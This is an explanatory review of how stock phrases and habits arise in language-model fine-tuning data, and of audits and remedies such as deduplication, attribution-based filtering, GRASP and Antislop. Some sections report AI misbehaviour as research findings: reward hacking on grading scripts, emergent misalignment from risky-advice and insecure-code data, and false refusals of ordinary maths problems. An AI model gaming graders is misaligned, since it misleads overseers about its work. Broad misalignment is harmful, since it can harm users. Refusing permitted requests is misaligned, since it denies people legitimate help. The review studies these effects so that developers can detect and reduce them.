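Auditors should also make a separate table of openers for each kind of answer. If 2% of a dataset consists of refusals and every refusal starts with the same apology, the apology accounts for only 2% of all openers and looks harmless. But it accounts for 100% of the openers in refusals, and this pattern produced many false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments.

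### Compression

Compression programs such as gzip save space by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) joins all the texts together and computes

CR = original size / compressed size

A higher ratio means more repetition, but other papers reverse the scale, including *SPA* (2026), a study of ways to teach models new facts.

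Longer texts tend to get higher ratios, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean the writing is more formulaic. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles averaging 452 words had a ratio of 2.62, their first three sentences 2.37, and short human-written summaries 2.28. *SPA* controls for length by discarding texts of fewer than 100 words and cutting the rest to exactly 100.

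The compression ratio also depends on whether the program compresses texts together or one at a time. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that machine-written text compressed to 0.587 of its original size and human text to 0.541, so the machine text was less repetitive by this measure. But the paper plots a ratio for each sample, which reflects repetition within that sample and can't detect a phrase that occurs once in every answer.

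Compressing whole answers together isn't very sensitive to openers either. A five-token opener is 2.5% of a 200-token answer, so compressing the openers to nothing would make the file only about 2.5% smaller. An auditor can instead compress just the first 20 tokens of each answer, where the same opener makes up a quarter of the text. The order of the answers also matters, because gzip finds repeats only within about 32 kilobytes, or a few dozen answers of this length.

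*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends combining the compression ratio with other measures that don't duplicate it. One is self-repetition, which counts how many other texts contain each four-word sequence in a text. This would catch "I'm sorry, but I" but not "Certainly!" on its own, because it is only one word.

### Templates in OLMo's answers

None of these counts would group "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" with "a humorous insight into the perceived class". The two phrases share only the word "a", but they have the same sequence of parts of speech. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines templates as the 100 most frequent part-of-speech sequences in each collection of texts. When models summarised film reviews, an average of 95% of their summaries contained at least one six-word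 template, compared with 38% of the human texts.

The difference looks smaller after adjusting for length, as the results for film reviews show.

| Text | Contains a template | Templates per word |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original human reviews | 29.3% | 0.001 |
| Human-written summaries | 46.4% | 0.040 |
| OLMo-7B | 97.0% | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.6% | 0.043 |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% | 0.151 |

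Per word, OLMo and GPT-4o used templates about as often as human summary writers, while Llama-3-70B used them nearly four times as often. Subject matter also affects how often templates appear, since 83% of human-written summaries of medical evidence contained one.

OLMo's training data is public, so Shaib and colleagues could look for the source of its templates. They tagged a sample of 10 billion tokens of pretraining text and listed its 50,000 most common six-word patterns. About 75% of OLMo's templates were on the list, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. The model also learned the templates early. In its first saved version, after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, text that fitted them was already much easier for the model to predict than other text.

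The OLMo model in these tests had gone through instruction tuning and preference training, so most of its templates evidently remained after both and don't seem to have come from fine-tuning. But a sequence such as article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, noun is common in any English text, and Shaib and colleagues selected their templates for being common. Some of the match between OLMo's answers and its pretraining data may be due to English grammar alone.

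The result also shouldn't be extended to openers. Chang and colleagues found that "Certainly!" was rare in Qwen's base models but frequent after reward-based training. A model can learn its first word in later training even if it learned most of its grammar in pretraining. Both findings concern older models.

### What deduplication does to a model

The evidence for deduplication comes mainly from pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after removing repeated text, then generated text from them without a prompt. When the model was trained on the original data, 1.9% of the tokens it generated belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicates reduced this to 0.19%, and removing long shared passages reduced it to 0.14%. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well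 as the original model, or better. A year later, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed the benefit but cautioned that no deduplication method catches all repeated text.

Newer pretraining studies suggest that keeping one copy is not always best. *FineWeb2* (2025) found that the benefit of deduplication varied considerably between languages, and that using the number of copies to decide how often to repeat a document helped. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), keeping a variable number of copies scored an average of 52.9, compared with 52.1 for keeping one.

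Fine-tuning gives weaker results. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built sets of 31,600 reasoning demonstrations from science questions answered by DeepSeek-R1. They removed no repeated questions, exact repeats only, or both exact repeats and fuzzy matches, and collected 1, 4 or 16 answers per question. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average scores on maths, programming and science tests after training.

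| Repeated questions removed | 1 answer each | 4 answers each | 16 answers each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Exact and fuzzy | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

There is no clear trend, given standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points. For their final dataset, Guha and colleagues removed exact repeats of maths and science questions, kept all the programming questions, and used 16 answers per question in all three subjects. They deduplicated only the questions, so the experiment does not test what happens when fewer reasoning traces start with the same word.

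*Benchmark Shadows* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from removing repeated prompts. Scores rose on instruction-following tests and tasks involving images but hardly changed on general language tests. These experiments also concern repeated prompts, not repeated phrases in the answers.

### Choosing varied examples

Developers can select examples to make a dataset as varied as possible instead of deleting copies, if they can measure variety. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, assembled 53 datasets of 10,000 demonstrations each, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each one, and had GPT-4 grade the models. They checked how well various measures of diversity predicted the grades.

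Measures based on vocabulary did badly. The best known, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of −0.27 with performance. Most embedding-based measures did much better, but they have flaws. Adding up the distances between all pairs gives too much weight to pairs that are far apart, so a dataset made of two tight clusters can look varied.

Yang and colleagues' own measure, NovelSum, gives each example a novelty score and adds up the scores:

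v(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (1 / rankᵢⱼ) · √σ(xⱼ) · d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

d is the distance between the embeddings of two examples. The rank is 1 for the nearest neighbour of xᵢ and 2 for the next, so close neighbours count most. The density σ is high where the full collection has many examples close together. This happens in mathematics, where small differences in meaning can matter a lot.

NovelSum's correlation with performance was 0.97 for LLaMA and 0.90 for Qwen-2.5-7B. When Yang and colleagues used it to choose training examples for LLaMA, the model scored 78.1% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, compared with 75.5% when the examples were chosen at random. That is a modest gain for such a high correlation. Some of the 53 datasets had as few as 100 distinct examples. Most sensible measures would rank these last, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation also depends on the exact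 formula, and ignoring the ranks reduced it to 0.55 for LLaMA.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, found that the wording of answers mattered more than the subjects of the prompts. They varied how many different tokens the answers contained, counting only tokens of middling frequency, which carry most of the meaning. Models trained on the most varied answers scored higher than models trained on the least varied, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale with 10,000 answers and by about 10 with 30,000. Performance also correlated with the entropy of all the tokens in the answers (0.58) and more strongly with answer length (0.73), but variety still helped when all the answers had about 500 tokens. More varied tokens in the prompts made the models worse.

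This is only a weak argument against stock phrases. Li and colleagues' method excludes tokens that occur more than 500 times in the data, which would include "Certainly" in any dataset where it is a common opener. NovelSum measures distances between whole examples, so a shared first word would barely affect its score. A dataset can therefore score well on both measures even if every answer starts with the same word.

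### When repeating examples helps

Models sometimes benefit from seeing the same demonstrations many times. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on long reasoning traces for a fixed 51,200 updates, which could cover 51,200 traces once each or 400 traces 128 times each. The table gives average accuracy on two years of AIME and on GPQA.

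| Passes × traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The gains stopped once a model could predict nearly every token in its training traces. Further repetition made little difference to Olmo but harmed both Qwen models, the smaller one badly.

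Much of the improvement seems to come from Olmo learning to finish its answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. After one pass through the data, it finished within the space limit only 24% of the time, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which fits Lippmann and Yang's results.

Yang and colleagues got the opposite result for general chat, where datasets with only 100 distinct examples produced their worst LLaMA models. The different tasks may explain this. Chatbot users may ask about anything, whereas long reasoning has a form that a model can learn from a few hundred examples and apply to problems it could already partly solve. Neither group measured how repetition affected stock phrases.

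### Is a frequent phrase a harmful one?

A count can establish that a phrase is common, and a comparison can establish that it tends to accompany a certain kind of answer. Neither shows that a model relies on it. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, published a method that tests for reliance in models that classify text:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
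2. A statistical test checks whether the pattern goes with a particular label. The pattern has to pass again on a separate part of the data.
3. The classifier labels examples in which the pattern points to the wrong answer. If it makes the expected mistake more often than usual, the pattern goes on to the last test.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls reliably by more than a small set amount, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

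Ten patterns passed the statistical test on natural language inference, the task in which annotators' habits revealed the labels. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT, a small model, but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. Both models trained on the same examples, so the data alone doesn't determine which patterns a model uses.

One of the strongest patterns combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction label were ten times higher with this pattern than without it (an odds ratio of 10), but neither model relied on it. On film reviews, individual words had odds ratios averaging about 5 with positive or negative labels, and none of the thirteen patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test passed. That is less surprising, because the edited review had to keep its sentiment, so other words still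 conveyed it.

In a check of 100 edits, six had changed the correct label. When an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the measured effect could be larger than the effect of any one pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two steps to RewardBench2, a set of better and worse chatbot answers for testing reward models. Apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 in the safety questions, and a teacherly opener was associated with the preferred answers in mathematics. They had no reward model to test at this stage, so they could not check whether one relies on these phrases. An apology may appear in the better answer to a dangerous request simply because refusing was right.

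For chat models, the closest equivalent is an experiment that changes only the phrase and keeps everything else the same. Kim and Kim did this by adding "Thank you for asking!" to their refusals, and Lin and colleagues did it by forcing reasoning traces to begin with "To". Such a test can also show that a phrase is useful, as "Okay" is for Qwen3.

### A short audit

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

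1. **Remove accidental copies.** Delete exact duplicates and near-duplicates, comparing prompts and answers separately. Keep a record of how many copies each example had, and don't delete a prompt merely because its refusal matches another.
2. **Count the openers.** Tabulate the first one, three and five words for each kind of answer and each teacher model. Report the share of the most common opener and the effective number of openers.
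3. **Look beyond the first words.** Cut the answers to equal length, compress them together, and list the most common four-word sequences and part-of-speech templates. Ye and colleagues' shuffle test can pick out other tokens that don't depend on the prompt.
4. **Compare with human writing.** Run the same counts on human answers to similar requests, since recipes and medical summaries are formulaic whoever writes them.
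5. **Check what each phrase goes with.** Compute its odds ratio with refusals, long answers or particular subjects, and repeat the calculation on data that played no part in finding the phrase.
6. **Test the model.** Fine-tune two small copies on data that differs only in the suspect phrase, then compare their accuracy, false refusals and answer length. If only the phrase itself changes, the remaining question is whether readers mind it.

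## Does removing or rewriting the examples remove the habit?

For years, developers have tried to stop models from using stock phrases by deleting the fine-tuning examples that contain them. In the most thorough public test, deleting such examples reduced refusals but made little difference to six other habits, most of which the model seems to have had before fine-tuning.

### What developers filter

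Developers often notice a phrase only after a first round of training. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7B model on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model then prefaced answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They filtered out such answers and also selected for helpfulness, which left about 200,000 conversations. Because the two steps together removed 86% of the data, this case doesn't show how much the phrase filter achieved by itself.

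*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that early rounds of Meta's training data contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies. Meta's developers identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and reduced the proportion of examples that contained them, without removing them all. This makes sense for phrases that are sometimes appropriate, because supervised fine-tuning tends to reproduce the proportions in the data.

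A filter can also target something that accompanies the phrase. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) associates training examples that mention a date cutoff, the point at which a model's knowledge ends, with models inventing cutoff dates and prefacing answers with "As an AI language model...". The OLMo 2 developers removed those examples from the data for the 1B and 32B models. The resulting dataset had about 866,000 prompts, 8% fewer than the one for the 7B and 13B models, though it also included other small changes.

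*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model, describes two filters for reasoning traces. One removes traces that keep repeating the same word sequences. The other searches for phrases such as "our nation/party", because some teacher models occasionally wrote from a nationalist point of view. The first filter checks for repetition within a single trace, so it would not detect that thousands of traces all start with "Okay".

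These sources describe filters but do not test them in controlled experiments, and changes between generations of commercial models are just as hard to interpret. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that newer models from both OpenAI and Anthropic apologise less when they refuse. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, OpenAI's refusals shifted from apologising towards judging the request and redirecting the user. The study does not establish whether the companies intended this or it was a side effect of training for other goals.

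### Refusals and benchmark scores

Removing a habit may also affect a model's other abilities. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) combined conversations from their chat app with a public dataset, then removed answers that withheld what the user had asked for, about a third of the data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each version and tested both models on MMLU, BBH, HumanEval (programming) and DROP (reading passages and calculating from them).

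| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained with refusals | Trained without refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

The model trained without refusals did better on all four tests, but on the last two it was still worse than the model before any fine-tuning. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is five more correct programs. Bekbayev and colleagues also didn't train a control model with a random third of the data removed, so the improvement could have come from removing poor answers in general or from training on less data.

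If refusals did cause the lower scores, the model may not have lost any skill. In the experiments on refusal triggers, one Llama 3 model refused nearly all the school maths problems it received, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer on a test. The comparison also doesn't cover safety, which is why developers include refusals.

### Seven habits in Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee used random removal as the baseline in experiments they published on the Alignment Forum in 2026. They started from a checkpoint (a saved version) of Olmo 3 7B taken after mid-training but before SFT. Mid-training comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on maths, code, instruction following and reasoning traces.

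To keep costs down, they fine-tuned the checkpoint with LoRA, the low-rank method, at a rank of 64. They used about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data that Olmo's developers had used, with the same mix of categories. They then chose seven habits that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the checkpoint:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
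- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers that favour the Chinese Communist Party
- assuring users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and suggesting something else

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each model's answers to 100 questions per habit. To find the training examples responsible, Rosser and Lee tried four kinds of attribution method:

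- **Probe.** A larger Olmo model writes answers that strongly show the habit and answers that strongly show its opposite. A simple classifier learns which internal activations separate the two groups, then scores the training examples by their activations.
- **Model as judge.** Gemini 3 Flash reads every training example and rates how likely it is to encourage the habit.
- **Activation changes.** This method measures how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on questions that bring out the habit. It gives high scores to training examples on which the activations changed in a similar way.
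- **EK-FAC.** This method uses gradients, which indicate how each example would change the parameters, to estimate the example's influence on the habit.

For each method and habit, Rosser and Lee deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores, retrained from the checkpoint and tested the new model. They repeated this with the top 25%, and compared each result with the result of deleting the same number of examples at random.

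Targeted deletion generally did no better than random deletion. Refusal was the clear exception, and the probe and the judge were the best methods for finding the examples behind it. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, and the model scored like the original checkpoint on all the other habits too.

In another test, Rosser and Lee deleted more and more of the examples that the judge linked to presenting both sides. The habit declined, but it declined just as fast when they deleted examples at random.

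Deleting 2,500 of the 25,000 examples did not make the model use "your feelings are valid" any less. Only about 50 of the 25,000 (0.2%) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ranking method may not have picked all 50. The judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference and hedging. A plain search for the phrase would have guaranteed that every example containing it was removed.

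### Habits without their examples

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the checkpoint only on programming problems or only on reasoning and science problems, leaving out nearly everything that could have taught these habits directly. Most of the habits still appeared, including the liberal lean and the tendency to present both sides. Bold text and reassurance about feelings were less common than after training on the full mixture, and refusals did not increase.

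Refusals fell when the examples most closely linked to refusal were deleted from the full mixture, and returned when Rosser and Lee added those examples to the programming data. The examples were therefore needed for much of the habit and were enough to bring it back.

For bold text, they rewrote the examples instead of deleting them, removing every bold marker from the training data. The share of answers containing bold did not fall. This is surprising, because each rewritten answer trains the model to write a plain word where it might have put a marker. The measure could have hidden a partial effect, though, since an answer with one bold word counts the same as an answer with thirty.

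The checkpoint itself provides another test, but it is hard to compare with an assistant because it often wandered off the subject and gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time. It may have shown few of the habits because it wasn't acting as an assistant. To correct for this, Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, counted only its usable answers.

These corrections brought the checkpoint closer to the fine-tuned model and closed the gap for some habits. A clear gap remained for bold text, reassurance and refusal, the three habits that training on code had brought out least. Starting with "Okay" had no effect on refusals.

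Rosser and Lee then took answers from the developers' finished model and cut them off just before a habit appeared. When the checkpoint continued these answers, it showed most of the habits without any fine-tuning. Reassurance and refusal were the only two that seemed to come from fine-tuning.

### Could the methods find the right examples?

Attribution methods that didn't work would also do no better than chance, so Rosser and Lee tried them on a dataset in which they knew the source of the problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete.

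| Method of choosing | Risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all the risky examples, and deleting them eliminated the problem. The probe also worked well, so at least these two methods can identify examples that teach a distinctive behaviour.

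But this was a much easier task, because half of the dataset was bad, all the bad examples were about one subject, and each method could delete half of the data. Random deletion removed about half of the risky advice, yet misalignment fell by only a quarter. A habit that clearly comes from the fine-tuning data can therefore survive a large cut, so the fact that Olmo's habits survived smaller cuts doesn't prove that they came from somewhere else.

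### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee suggest that most of the habits were already part of an assistant persona, a character the model could play before SFT. On this account, fine-tuning makes the model adopt that persona more consistently, and the habits come with it. Almost any examples of helpful answers would have this effect, including answers to programming problems. This kind of elicitation would explain why no small group of examples is responsible.

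SFT might instead teach the habits, with thousands of examples each contributing a little. The results of training on code fit both explanations, since programming answers might carry faint traces of the same style. The tests on the checkpoint favour elicitation more clearly because they involve no fine-tuning.

If a model has a habit before SFT, it did not necessarily learn it from ordinary web text. Olmo's mid-training data already included the Tulu 3 demonstrations, which Olmo's developers later adapted for SFT. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some experiments from a checkpoint saved before mid-training. That checkpoint needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and it then had mostly the same habits.

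Filtering worked somewhat better from this starting point, especially for reassurance about feelings when 10% of the examples were removed. Training on code alone also reproduced the assistant's habits less fully. Some of the original failure therefore probably came from assistant data in mid-training, which the SFT filter did not cover. A developer who wants to remove a phrase may have to filter the data in both stages.

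Rosser and Lee's low-cost training also limits their result. Their model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the developers' release of Olmo 3. Low-rank training may draw out existing habits more than it teaches new ones, since in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments it mostly changed how sentences began. Full fine-tuning on all the data might teach more of these habits directly, and filtering might then remove more of them.

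The strongest objection to the experiment with bold text comes from a reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help. Removing bold from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it, but the reader couldn't reproduce the original rise in bold from 29% before fine-tuning to 96% after. The checkpoint already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning when the prompts were in a chat template. The replication was informal and may have used different questions.

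If that figure is right, it supports the elicitation account, because most of the habit would have existed before SFT. But it also weakens the claim that rewriting the data has no effect, and shows how much the conclusion depends on the way researchers prompt a model that isn't yet an assistant.

Reassurance about feelings doesn't fit neatly into either category. Rosser and Lee concluded that models learn it during SFT, yet the habit remained after they filtered the data. Models may learn it from many sympathetic answers that never use the word "valid", or the filters may have missed the examples that teach it.

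### Remedies that keep the examples

Several other remedies leave the examples in place and change something else.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a shared pattern from training updates | How the model learns from the examples | A second fine-tuning run |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompts used in training | The developer has to know the habit in advance |
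| Blocking phrases during writing | Which tokens the software accepts | Much slower output with a long list |
| Training against a list of phrases | The model's preferences where those phrases start | Access to the model's parameters, and new training for each model |
| An instruction in the system prompt | What the model reads before answering | A slightly longer prompt, and it may backfire |

A further option, giving boilerplate tokens less weight during training, can improve accuracy, but its effect on chat openers is unknown.

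### Blocking a shared pattern

A method from May 2026 doesn't require anyone to identify the bad examples or even the habit. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, call it GRASP. It assumes that an unwanted habit pushes the model in the same direction in every example, while the task itself pushes in many directions. The procedure has three steps:

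1. Fine-tune the model as usual with a low-rank method, and keep the resulting change to each matrix of parameters.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in each change, given by two vectors u and v.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model, start again, and remove that pattern from every update.

If g is the update that an example calls for, the method uses this instead:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern the update contains. Subtracting that part from the update stops the model from learning to rely on the pattern more, but doesn't remove its existing reliance.

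In one test, a 32B model fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned. Under the stricter count, which includes incoherent answers, 59.1% of its answers to general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with none with GRASP. The model still learned its task with GRASP, producing vulnerable code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

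The last of the three tests used human-written text. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political subjects rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.40 with GRASP. The GRASP model's financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 for substance, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 before fine-tuning.

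Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test stock phrases, and the method may work less well on chat data. The strongest pattern in a chat dataset could be the general shift into the role of an assistant. Blocking that shift might leave a model that hardly answers questions, as happened in Rosser and Lee's run on ethical frameworks.

The method also assumes that the original model gives the habit a low probability, so that learning the habit produces larger updates than learning the task. A habit that the model already had would not meet that condition. GRASP may therefore work for much the same habits as filtering, although the developer does not have to find the examples.

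### Asking for the habit during training

Inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues used against the "ambiance" cue, asks for the unwanted habit in the training prompts but not afterwards.

The error term in SFT suggests how naming an opener in the prompt could weaken the habit. If a model gives "Certainly!" a probability of 1%, a demonstration that starts with the word has an error term of 0.99, which pushes the word's score up. Suppose the developer adds "Begin with 'Certainly!'" to the prompts of exactly those demonstrations, and the model already obeys such an instruction 95% of the time. The error term is then only 0.05, so much less carries over to prompts without the instruction. The developer has to know which phrase to name, but can keep the rest of each answer.

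In one experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) applies the technique to a worse behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a grading script without properly doing the task. The researchers built 17 training sets of 970 examples each, and the share of examples showing reward hacking ranged from none to all. Those examples had a system prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script, while the rest had an ordinary assistant prompt.

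The study's main finding is that diluting poisoned data can strengthen its effect. A filter that misses some bad examples leaves them diluted in the remaining data, so removing half of the bad examples may not reduce the habit by half.

### Training against a list of phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tackled repetition in the finished model. They compared 2,000 stories from each of several models with human writing and listed the words and phrases the models overused. The name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common in stories from Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as in human text.

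Their first tool works while the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the software goes back to its first token, makes that token less likely and chooses again. If s is the chosen strength of the ban, from 0 to 1, the new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

With s = 0.2, the ban divides a word's probability by 100. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestries, and at some point "tapestry" has a probability of 99% while the next option, "mural", has 0.05%. The ban reduces "tapestry" to 0.99%, which is still about twenty times the probability of "mural". The software ignores options less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so it excludes "mural" and the essay can still use "tapestry".

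This method can suppress every listed phrase without reducing writing quality, but the backtracking slowed output by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, since few people would need such long lists.

Their second tool trains the model itself to avoid the listed phrases. Each training example stops just before one would begin, as in "Once upon a time, Princess". Training then makes "Elara" less likely and several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", more likely. Once an alternative leads "Elara" by a set margin, training stops increasing that lead. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens.

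The table compares this method with DPO, the usual form of preference training, on Gemma-3-12B. Language models graded the writing.

| Training | Reduction in listed phrases | Writing quality | Long stories | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 59.0 |
| Antislop, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Antislop, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 59.2 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 54.1 |
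| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 57.1 |

DPO removed slightly fewer phrases and did far more damage to the writing. One likely reason is that it promoted only one alternative at a time. Ren and Sutherland described a "squeezing effect", in which probability taken from a rejected answer mostly goes to whatever was already most likely.

Antislop training also harmed performance, with a lower MMLU score when it targeted 2,000 phrases. Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its output layer, and the listed phrases decreased by only 66%.

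### What a list leaves out

In an independent study from November 2026, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde tested an Antislop version of a larger Gemma model. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, mostly to study names, but also counted the first four words of sentences. Antislop training had halved the concentration of sentence openers in English but left the most common Spanish pattern unchanged.

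The difference probably arises because Paech and colleagues built their list of phrases from English stories, so it doesn't target the model's Spanish. Habits that recur across models may also need separate attention in each language. The most common Spanish phrase for starting a sentence in the middle of a story appeared in the output of all 20 models.

Even within one language, banning a phrase can lead a model to repeat a different one. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model to avoid its 20 most common names. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from about 7% to under 2%, but some repetition shifted to new names, such as "Fitzwilliam" in the Antislop model and "Hemlock" in the ordinary Gemma model. The share of English names that appear in official records of real names also fell, from 52% to 20%.

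An opener could behave in the same way. If "Sure!" is a model's clear second choice, banning "Certainly!" may just make the model say "Sure!" instead. Keeping a running count across answers and penalising any new favourite as it emerges can prevent this. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did this for names by having the model propose several sets of names for each story and rejecting sets that contained overused ones. Repetition fell by 95%, but the method used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. They have not yet tried it on openers.

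### Asking the model to stop

An instruction in the system prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but a general one did not work for Mozo Quesada and colleagues. When they told 20 models to avoid clichéd names, repetition rose in 13 of them, though the average increase was small enough to be due to chance. In one case the instruction also raised the concentration of sentence openers from 32.5% to 53.8%. Paech and colleagues also warn that telling a model to avoid certain words can backfire, perhaps because mentioning a word makes the model more likely to use it.

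A specific list of forbidden names worked much better than the general request, although it created new favourites. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins and pigeons was also specific. Such an instruction works only while it is in the prompt and doesn't change the model's underlying preferences.

Developers can make the effect more permanent by using a prompt to clean up the next model's training data. In later rounds, Meta's developers used system prompts to steer the tone, style and formatting of Llama's answers, then selected some of those answers as demonstrations. The next version could learn to write in the improved style without the prompt. But any stock phrases that the prompt encouraged would also enter the data.

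### When filtering should work

Filtering is most likely to work when the habit is new to the model and comes from examples that the developer can identify. Deleting examples stops them from strengthening a habit during training, but doesn't weaken a habit the model already had. Refusal in Olmo 3 and bad financial advice in the control experiment met both conditions. Presenting both sides of a question met neither, since the checkpoint already did this and training on code made it more common.

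The examples behind even a very specific habit can be found. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Those stories are good candidates for filtering, but finding them does not show that removing them would end the habit.

The effect of deleting examples also depends on what the remaining ones teach. Every answer has to open somehow, so the remaining answers still train the model on openings. If a developer deletes all the answers that open with "Certainly!" from the dataset with nine openers, each of the other eight now accounts for 12.5% of the data, and SFT pushes the probability of "Certainly!" towards zero. Deleting the 50 or so examples that call someone's feelings valid doesn't have this effect, because it may leave few examples of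 how else to comfort a distressed user. Rewriting those replies would be better, since the model would then learn an alternative for the same situation.

By this reasoning, openers should be easier to filter than most of the habits Rosser and Lee studied, but they did not test any openers. Reward-based training can also introduce an opener that a model did not learn from demonstrations, as happened with "Certainly!" in Chang and colleagues' Qwen models.

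Retraining took most of the time and money in Rosser and Lee's project, so it makes sense to run cheaper checks first. A developer can prompt the pre-SFT model using a proper chat template, start its answer where the habit usually appears, and see whether it continues the same way. The developer can also train that model briefly on unrelated material, such as programming problems, and see whether the habit appears. If it appears in either test, removing examples from the SFT data will probably do little. If it appears in neither, the developer can delete the suspected examples and compare the result with that of deleting the same number at random.
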